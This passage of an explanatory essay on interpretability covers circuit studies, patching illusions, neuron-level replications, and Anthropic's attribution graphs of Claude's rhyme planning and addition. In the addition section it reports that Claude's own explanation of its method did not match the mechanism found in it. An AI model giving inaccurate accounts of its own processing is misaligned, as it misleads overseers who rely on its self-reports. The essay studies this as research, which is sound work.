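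The dictionary study changed the claim about the algorithm, because the network uses different features for the two orders of the names. Many people have also described the circuit without repeating the experiments, and the description has changed slightly in the retelling. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. In the GPT-5 answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, these heads lower John's score directly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* says more loosely that they suppress the wrong name, which could mean either mechanism.

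The two versions predict different results. If the heads lowered John's score directly, path patching from them to the output should have had a large effect, but Wang and colleagues found large direct effects only from a few heads in the final layers. A reader who checks only the group names would miss the mistake, because both versions use the same names.

### Swapping a direction the model doesn't use

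In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a problem with patching a direction in activation space instead of a whole component, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The patch can produce exactly the predicted change in output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", a connection that could affect the output but normally carries no signal.

A network with three units is enough to show how. Let x be 1 if John comes first in the sentence and −1 if he comes second, and let

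u = x  d = 0  t = x  y = 2d + t

The output y always equals x. The network gets it from t alone, because u has no connection to the output and d is always zero. Suppose an interpreter searches only the plane formed by u and d for where the network keeps x. The base sentence has x = −1 and the source has x = 1.

| What the base receives from the source | u | d | t | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
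| u | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| d | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The sum u + d, with the difference u − d unchanged | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both u and d | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Swapping in the source's value of the sum makes the network give the source's answer. The sum gets its information from u and affects the output through d, although the network uses neither to compute y. Sutter and colleagues' parasite features work in much the same way.

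Ablating the sum would also mislead the interpreter. The sum averages 0, and setting it to 0 without changing the difference gives u = −0.5 and d = 0.5 for the base, so y = 0 and the answer is lost. But ablating u and d together has no effect, and neither does patching them together, as the last row shows. The interpreter should be suspicious when a swap works along one direction but fails for a larger set of activations that contains that direction.

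Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that perfectly good explanations can also count as illusions by this definition. The same toy network can illustrate their point. Raising t by 3 is equivalent to making two changes to (u, d, t), one after the other:

(0, 0, 3) = (1, −1, 2) + (−1, 1, 1)

The direction (1, −1, 2) is disconnected, because moving along it changes y by 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The direction (−1, 1, 1) is dormant, because −u + d + t is zero for every input. So even t, the unit that really carries the answer, is the sum of a disconnected part and a dormant part.

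The algebra therefore doesn't distinguish the real pathway from the false one. They differ in that t is a unit and the sum u + d is a mixture of two, but this counts against the mixture only if units are the network's real parts. That assumption is reasonable inside an MLP layer, where the network transforms each unit separately, but less so for the running total to which the attention heads add their outputs, because heads can read from and write to it in any direction.

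Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions reported in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method. They present an example from the Mary and John task in which it works properly, helped by what the original circuit study had shown about where to look. The dispute concerns whether the model normally keeps the information where the swap is made, and doesn't affect the causal claim that the swap changes the output.

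### Eighteen neurons and The Lion King

If units are a network's real parts, interpretability researchers might do better to study them directly. Most stopped doing so because a single unit often responds to seemingly unrelated things, but several groups tried again in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons, the units in MLP layers, can be used to describe a model's behaviour with as few active parts as a sparse dictionary. In a standard test, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model wrote a singular or plural verb.

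The strongest claims came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. He was one of the researchers who first described such packing, so he is partly correcting himself. He now thinks a neuron usually starts with one job and later takes on related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself".

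Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing". In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2023 illusion paper, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and says several of the examples still look mixed to him.

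*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one of Goodfire's demonstrations, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. The researchers removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons that they had found with an attribution graph, a diagram of which components influenced an answer. The model then answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

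This is good evidence for a causal claim about the 18 neurons. It doesn't show whether all 18 are necessary, whether other neurons would work as well, or whether "Lion King" is the right name for what they contribute. According to Yavuz, the public account doesn't include how Goodfire chose the group's size or what it replaced the activations with.

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Yavuz tested claims of the same kind on smaller models. He selected 12 neurons and tried every subset of them, which is feasible because there are only 2¹² = 4,096. He didn't test Goodfire's neurons, since the 32-billion-weight model was too large for his hardware, and he doesn't claim to refute Goodfire's result.

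### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

In his first study, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one:

m = score(right) − score(wrong)

For each question he selected 12 neurons, largely by how much the margin fell when he set them to zero. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The group's effect was almost exactly the sum of the individual neurons' effects. The results carried over to reworded questions, and zeroing a group selected on the original questions reduced the margin by 24% on ten new ones. The same neuron had the strongest effect for every question.

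When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with the ones they take on other capital questions, the margin changed by no more than about 1%. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, the replacement should have removed it, so the result is evidence against calling them capital-city neurons or saying that they hold the answer.

The explanation is that the neurons hardly vary. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 but differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. If the damage is roughly proportional to the change in activation, swapping in another question's values should reduce the margin by

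27% × 0.12 / 2.53 ≈ 1.3%

which is close to what Yavuz found. The model needs the neurons to supply a nearly constant signal, much as a lamp needs electricity whatever book someone is reading under it. Setting them to zero removes the signal, while activations from another question preserve it.

Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages instead of zeros because of this problem. Yavuz also cites Zhang and Nanda, who showed that conclusions from patching depend on the replacement activations and on how the researcher measures the effect. Causal claims are still objective despite these choices. Setting these neurons to zero lowers the margin, giving them another question's activations doesn't, and anyone can repeat both experiments. It is a mistake to omit the replacement from the claim, or to infer from the first result that the neurons carry information about a particular capital.

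A random-neuron control can't detect this mistake because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than most, which is also true of neurons that supply an essential constant signal.

### From Scar to Simba in three smaller models

Yavuz's second study resembled Goodfire's demonstration more closely. He wrote 20 questions that each require two facts. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires knowing that the main character is Simba and that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge.

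The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They got nearly all the individual facts right but combined them correctly only about half the time. Yavuz kept the questions that each model answered correctly by a clear margin, which left 11 for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma. For each question, he replaced the activations of 12 neurons at the last position with their activations from a simpler question whose answer was the bridge, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

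Qwen's answers included these:

| Question | Normal answer | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King? | Scar | Simba |
| What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located? | Paris | France |
| What language is spoken in the country whose capital is Madrid? | Spanish | Spain |
| In which country is the city where the Beatles were formed? | England | Liverpool, England |
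| What was the first name of Steve Wozniak's co-founder, who later led Apple? (reworded) | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |

The patched answer began with the bridge for 9 of 11 questions in Qwen, 9 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. (The count includes "Liverpool, England", which also contains the right answer.) Patching random neurons in the same way never caused the switch. So an outsider working on three other models produced the kind of effect Goodfire reported, with a different intervention and a different way of choosing neurons. This supports the general causal claim more strongly than repeating the original experiment on Qwen3-32B would have, but it is weaker support for any claim about those 18 neurons.

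These neurons depend on the question, unlike those in the capital-city study. In Qwen, Yavuz had selected a separate group by zero ablation, and replacing its activations with those from another question did about as much damage as setting them to zero. When he applied a group chosen for one question to a second question, using activations from the second question's simpler version, the median effect was only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with 150% to 190% on the original question. An effect above 100% means the bridge overtakes the right answer.

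It is less clear whether the neurons represent the bridge. When Yavuz patched them with activations from an unrelated two-fact question, the margin still typically fell by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer. Even without any intervention, the models tend to give the bridge when they get such questions wrong, for example "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, and a disrupted model might just make the same mistake. Disruption can't explain the whole effect, though, because patching from the matching question also raised the bridge's own score, by a median of 4.1 points.

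Another reason for caution is that Yavuz took the activations from the point where the model was about to write "Simba". The neurons might represent Simba as a character, or they might just promote the word "Simba" as the next output. Either would produce the switch, but neither would show that the model normally identifies Simba before it answers "Scar", which is an algorithm claim that Yavuz doesn't make.

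### How many of the neurons are necessary

Patching all 12 neurons was rarely necessary. For a typical question that the full group could switch, four neurons were enough in Qwen and two in Llama and Gemma. Sometimes one was enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

Yavuz also looked for pairs of disjoint subsets, which share no neurons but each make the model prefer the bridge. He found them for 3 of the 10 questions that could be switched in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. For these questions, it would be wrong to say that the model's answer depends on one particular group of neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations in networks small enough to search completely, and Yavuz's result is a limited version of the same finding in real language models. Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues,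 who found circuits in large language models that have different structures but perform the same task equally well.

Disjoint subsets were common when the model's confidence was low, existing for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz calls this exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, but simple arithmetic suggests why the pattern would occur. Suppose each of 12 neurons can take one point off the margin. If the margin is 2.5, any three will switch the answer, and 12 neurons contain four separate sets of three. A margin of 6.5 takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven drawn from 12 must share at least two.

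For the same reason, no two sufficient subsets of the 12 neurons can be disjoint for the Lion King question in Llama or Gemma, where the smallest have eight and seven neurons. In Qwen, Yavuz patched each of four four-neuron subsets and let the model write its answer. The answer was "Simba" each time, but all four subsets included the same two neurons. His evidence that groups are replaceable therefore comes mostly from other questions.

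Whether a group looks unique thus depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer and partly on the 12 candidates. Yavuz chose neurons that appeared important individually, so he could have missed others that matter only in combination. He intervened only at the last position in the text and used only one random group per question, and the models have at most 1.7 billion weights. But he published his code, his saved results and a list of the definitions he changed after seeing data, so others can easily check his counts.

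### What the repetitions leave of the labels

An outsider can now check several causal claims without accepting the original names for the components involved. Certain late heads in GPT-2 small raise the score of the answer "Mary", and other heads contribute more when those are turned off. Changing small, carefully chosen groups of neurons can switch a model's answer from the last item in a chain of facts to an intermediate one, while changing random groups of the same size does not.

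Claims about what information a component carries have a more mixed record. The evidence for the position signal in GPT-2 small is still good. The capital-city neurons show no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. The neurons that produce "Simba" are specific to their question, but it isn't clear whether they represent the character, the word or part of what the model needs to reach "Scar".

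A neuron's label can also depend on whether an interpreter looks at its inputs or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output, and an automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This fits Yavuz's evidence of redundancy, but it also suggests that a fact can be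 spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Goodfire has since published a fuller technical account, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely, and compares them with random directions. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper adds evidence but does not come from an independent team.

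Goodfire or anyone else with enough computing power could test the "Lion King" label on the original 18 neurons by replacing their activations with those from riddles about other films. If the probability of "Scar" barely changed, there would be strong reason to doubt the label. If it fell, that would show that the neurons' activations at least depend on which film the riddle is about, and researchers could then test whether the neurons respond to *The Lion King* in questions unrelated to Scar or Simba.

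## Developers' studies of their own closed models: attribution graphs in Claude

Outsiders can check Goodfire's claims because Qwen3-32B is open-weight, but Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They reported that it plans the rhymes in its poems, and that the method it uses to add numbers differs from the one it describes when asked. Readers can study the published diagrams and the texts behind each label, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

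### A readable substitute

Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's steps in a substitute for the model, then tested some of them in Claude itself. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how they built the substitute. They kept Claude's attention layers and replaced its MLP layers with a kind of sparse dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary sparse dictionary rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, the features at one layer also help to predict the outputs of all later layers:

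a(ℓ) = f( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

x(ℓ) is the input to layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output. E and D are learned weights, and f sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a smaller research model with 18 layers and found that its most likely next word matched the original's for 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. The transcoder's average error was 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Haiku, so there is no reason to expect better agreement in Haiku.

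An agreement rate of 50% is too low for explaining particular answers, so the researchers correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They add an error term to every prediction:

true output = predicted output + error

The researchers also fix the attention patterns at the values from Claude's own run on that prompt. The corrected substitute then gives exactly Claude's output, but only because the error terms make up any difference. A dictionary that always predicted zero would match Claude just as well, because the error terms would supply everything the dictionary failed to predict. The match is therefore no evidence that the substitute works the way Claude does. Better evidence would be that most of the influence passes through features instead of error terms, and that the substitute responds to changes as Claude does.

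### From the substitute to a diagram

Once the researchers have fixed the attention patterns, the features affect one another by simple addition. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2 and an error term contributes 1, the total is 6, and half of it comes from "Texas". (These numbers are invented.) An attribution graph shows all the influences of this kind for one prompt.

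A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then read the texts that activate each remaining feature, name the features and group related ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered all the groups they needed.

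They also put features with mixed meanings into a group if part of the meaning was relevant to the prompt. One feature they included under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They disclosed this practice, which Morreale and colleagues later criticised, but readers could not tell from a group's label that it had been used.

Finally, the researchers intervene in Claude itself, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They can also swap one group for another. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento". They chose the labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

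Some of the tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried the intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. Within that range, the method guarantees some of the predicted changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers, which the method doesn't guarantee.

In broader tests of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues found that the predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer, so a single link in a graph deserves more trust than a long chain of links.

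Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the failures occur because the researchers fixed the attention patterns in advance. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why Claude attended to that word. The published cases all come from the successful quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample.

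### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline, the invisible character between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, looking for a word that rhymes only when it reached the end of the line.

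Their account combines four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | What they claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Changing certain features at the newline changes how the next line ends | With "rabbit" or "green" features added in 25 poems, the line ended in the added word in 70% of cases |
| Content | The features stand for particular words | The texts that activate them |
| Algorithm | Claude first finds possible endings, then writes a line that leads to one of them | Suppressing "rabbit" also changes earlier words in the line |
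| Cognitive label | Claude plans | It has more than one candidate and works backwards from a goal |

The causal claim has the best support because the researchers measured the effect in Claude's own output. They also tried the intervention at each position in the prompt, and it worked only at the newline. However, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the researchers didn't report how strongly they changed the features or how likely the new word was without the change. Without these figures, readers can't judge how strong an intervention was needed to produce the new word.

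The "green" feature is active wherever the word occurs, even when it is misspelt. It is an ordinary word feature, and only its position and effect make "green" a *planned* word. One of the published examples counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". A feature that promoted only the spelling "rabbit" would be unlikely to produce that ending, so this one may also represent something about the animal, although one line is very little evidence.

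In the printed examples, "rabbit" comes only at the end of a grammatical sentence, as in "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". This fits the claim that Claude uses a planning algorithm much better than the rival explanation that an active "rabbit" feature just makes Claude more likely to mention rabbits. In that case, the word would turn up anywhere in the line. A count of where the word fell in every line, including the failures, would be more convincing than chosen examples.

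The researchers found features of this kind in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Alignment Forum post about the study, says that Claude "decides on the word that the line should end with", without mentioning the proportion of poems. Qualifications are often lost in this way when a claim moves towards Latour and Woolgar's type 4.

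The label "planning" is easier to assess with a definition from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They require two things of an internal representation:

- *Forward planning.* It causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later on, beyond the very next word.
- *Backward planning.* It also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for that word.

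A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin early and use it later. But it would have written "is" anyway, so the example meets only the first condition. The definition treats planning as two causal claims, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the model intends anything. The definition also doesn't require the model to weigh alternatives, for which Lindsey and colleagues have weaker evidence. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, but an improvising model also gives some probability to several words at once.

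### Searching for the same plan in open models

Hanna and Ameisen applied their definition to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. This isn't a fully independent check, because Ameisen was a core contributor to both Anthropic papers and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work. But the models, code and transcoders are public.

The researchers first tested whether Qwen3 models plan one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model usually wrote "an", while the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers found features for the coming noun, and ablating them made the successful models less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five made the failing models more likely to write it. So the models do sometimes represent a coming word and use it to choose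 the current one.

The researchers found much less planning in couplets. They weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line, strengthened those for another rhyme and let the model write the second line. The larger models ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. But the earlier words in the line didn't lead toward it. When the researchers removed the last word and stopped intervening, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. With the intervention still on, the new rhyme was no more likely after the altered line than after the original one.

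The graphs suggest that the larger Qwen3 models instead usually get the rhyming sound near the end of the second line, when features for the end of a line of verse become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. In a few graphs for the largest model, features for a specific word appeared slightly before the word itself, often in set phrases such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen think these may be the beginnings of longer plans.

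Jacopin, who works alone and has no connection with Anthropic, tested four smaller models with up to 2.6 billion weights. He separated the claim that one position matters from the claims that this position is the newline and that it contains a plan. An intervention usually worked at only one position, but it was the one immediately before the rhyming word. Adding random directions also had its largest effect there, though that effect was much smaller than the intervention's. The last position before a word is where it is easiest to influence that word. This can't explain the result in Claude, where the effective position was several words earlier.

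He then stopped the poem at a newline, added a feature for a new word and let the model write the whole line. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, the added word was "around", and it became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The intervention was therefore strong enough to control the next word, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem.

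His choice of features might have been at fault. He had picked features that directly promote a word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had traced theirs back from a finished rhyme. So he ran another test on Gemma that didn't use features. He took two poems identical except for the last word of the third line, and patched everything the model had computed at the newline of one into the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activations at the newline did differ between the two poems, but the model didn't use the difference to choose the rhyme. Gemma may instead look back for the rhyming sound when it needs it, as Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger Qwen3 models.

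Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because his models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Results from larger open models give some support to the idea that size matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from activations at different positions. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model tested clearly had more information about the rhyme at the newline than at later positions, while models with up to 8 billion weights did not. Evidence from probes is weaker than evidence from an intervention would be.

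*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of backward planning. The researchers delete the last word of a line, remove the rest of the poem and ask the model to finish the line again. If the model wrote the line to lead up to "trick", it should choose "trick" more often than it does after other lines, even with no rhyme to suggest it. Anyone who can send text to a closed model could try a version of this without seeing the weights. It would test for one consequence of planning, though it wouldn't show where in the model the plan is represented.

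In Claude, features for the coming word appear at the newline, and the line changes to suit them. Nobody has yet reproduced this whole result in an open model. The open models tested so far may be too small. Repeating Jacopin's patching test on much larger ones is the obvious way to find out, since it doesn't require a transcoder.

His work also shows why access matters. An earlier analysis of his had reported rhyme features active just before the rhyme. He later found that the code had read the wrong activations and that the true values were exactly zero. Other people could have found this mistake from his public code and models, but only Anthropic could rerun the Claude experiment to check for a similar one.

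### Adding 36 and 59

The second case began with a much simpler prompt, 36 + 59. The graph for Claude's answer, 95, has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for answers near 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

The claims about what the features represent are unusually well supported, because the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Within that range, the record completely describes what each feature responds to. The researchers also used it to correct some of their labels. For example, after looking at ordinary text, they had thought a feature meant "the answer ends in 5" when it actually meant "6 plus 9". Ameisen and colleagues ask how much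 worse such errors must be for features about refusing requests, where nobody can list every case.

Part of the algorithm claim rests on mathematics that a reader can check without Claude. Suppose a unit adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, a and b, and is active when the total is above zero:

total(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c

Then

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

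because both sides contain the same contributions. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. The unit will therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. A network built from such units needs an intermediate step before it can recognise every sum of 5, and features for pairs such as "6 plus 9" provide one. The argument doesn't apply if the network first multiplies information from the two numbers, as attention does in the Clock.

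The causal evidence comes from changing features in Claude. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of such exact answers. More importantly, suppressing the features for either last digit disrupted the path for the last digit and left the size estimate mostly intact.

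The "6 plus 9" feature is also unexpectedly active when Claude has to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that responds to 9 plus 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label describes more than a response to plus signs.

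Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the method taught in school, saying that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. They conclude that Claude learned one way to add and another way to explain addition, since its training text contains many explanations written by people. A model's description of itself needs as much checking as a developer's.

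But the changed answers alone don't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 are both above 10. Someone who carried would also get 98 after the first change and 1998 after the journal swap. A better test would replace "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2", which ends in 3 and needs no carrying. Carrying would then give 83, because the tens would add up to only 8, while separate paths would give 93, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 3. The intact size estimate already favours separate paths, but this test would show the difference in the answer itself.

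Studies of other language models have reached partly similar results. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin and others found neurons that each follow a rough rule, such as promoting answers in a certain range. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the Clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues think their features may be another view of the same computation, and admit that theirs may not be the simplest way to divide it up. The evidence that the model computes an answer's last digit and its rough size separately is stronger than the evidence for any particular list of steps.

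"Heuristics", the usual word for these rough rules, is fairly harmless. Lindsey and colleagues make a larger claim when they say that Claude lacks "metacognitive" insight into its addition. Their evidence is that one of Claude's explanations didn't match one graph. Someone who described that mismatch without the word "metacognitive" would have less reason to assume that Claude has insight into anything else.

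### Repeating the method, and its choice of units

Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open-weight models two months after the original papers. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Hanna and Ameisen report that graphs of two-step questions in Gemma 2 2B look much like those for Claude. Several organisations can therefore make the method work, and at least one of its findings doesn't seem limited to Claude.

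Groups that repeat the method also adopt its assumptions, especially that features are the right units of analysis. Ameisen and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. To compensate, the researchers group features by hand, so the units in the final diagram are often groups they made themselves.

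The transcoder can also change the sequence of steps shown in the graph. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version combined them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model passes the information through seven steps, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

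Ameisen and colleagues chose transcoders over neurons partly because transcoders scored better on interpretability and on capturing the model's computation. Later work by Arora and colleagues and by Goodfire has made neurons look more promising. Dictionary learning also produces easily labelled features in random networks. Lindsey and colleagues expect that cross-layer transcoders are "not the best long-term abstraction". Much of their diagram might not survive a change of units, but their causal results could, because adding the same pattern at the newline would still change the rhyme.

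### Biology, microscopes and brain scans

Lindsey and colleagues justify their approach by comparing it with biology. They argue that training produces complicated networks from simple principles, much as evolution produces complicated organisms. They compare features to cells and their tools to a microscope, and argue that a microscope should be judged by the discoveries people make with it. They therefore consider qualitative case studies the best way to evaluate their method.

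Case studies are a reasonable way to find mechanisms, because one well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, even if nobody knows how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and don't claim more for them. They also say that many of the mechanisms surprised them, although they admit they didn't record their expectations beforehand.

The comparison with microscopy is weaker as a reason to trust the results. Other people could build a microscope and look at the same kind of pond water, but nobody outside Anthropic can use these methods on Claude. Membranes also separate cells whether or not anyone is looking, while the number and breadth of features depend on the size of the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues warn readers not to take the comparison with cells too literally and say that their notion of a feature is still "fuzzy".

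Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the field's long-term goal to an MRI scan for AI. An MRI scanner measures the patient directly, whereas an attribution graph describes a substitute model that researchers have trained to resemble the original. Real scans can also mislead people who skip the controls, as one study showed by finding apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

Critics such as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that an explanation of a system as complex as a language model can be both accurate and short enough to understand. Lindsey and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a faithful description of Claude's mechanisms would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". But the objection applies mainly to complete explanations, and the finding that a feature at the newline can change a rhyme doesn't depend on having one.

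Anthropic could make its claims easier to check without releasing Claude's weights. Outsiders could choose a hundred first lines of poems and write down what results they would expect if Claude plans ahead and if it improvises. Anthropic could then run the interventions and publish every result, including those for poems in which it found no plan.

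## Outside commentary and replication: the claimed global workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic made a much broader claim about Claude and gave outsiders more to check it with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can describe, hold in mind and reason with, and much more processing that it can't use in these ways. The paper calls the small set a "global workspace", a term from research on human consciousness.

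Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Claude's weights are still private, but Anthropic released code for the method and invited responses from neuroscientists, philosophers and an interpretability researcher at a rival company. It published the responses together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

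### The theory behind the name

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with very limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind or use it in a plan.

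In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which nerve cells with long connections carry the broadcast. It predicts that a stimulus at the limit of perception either sets off sudden, widespread activity, called "ignition", or fades away, with little in between.

"Conscious" is used here in a purely functional sense, which the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness: information is available for reasoning, action and speech. He distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to have an experience. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access consciousness.

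### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

At each position in a text, Claude keeps a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The model multiplies the final total by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for each token (a word or part of a word). An older technique, the logit lens, applies W_U to the total at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The technique works badly in early layers because later layers also change how the information is arranged.

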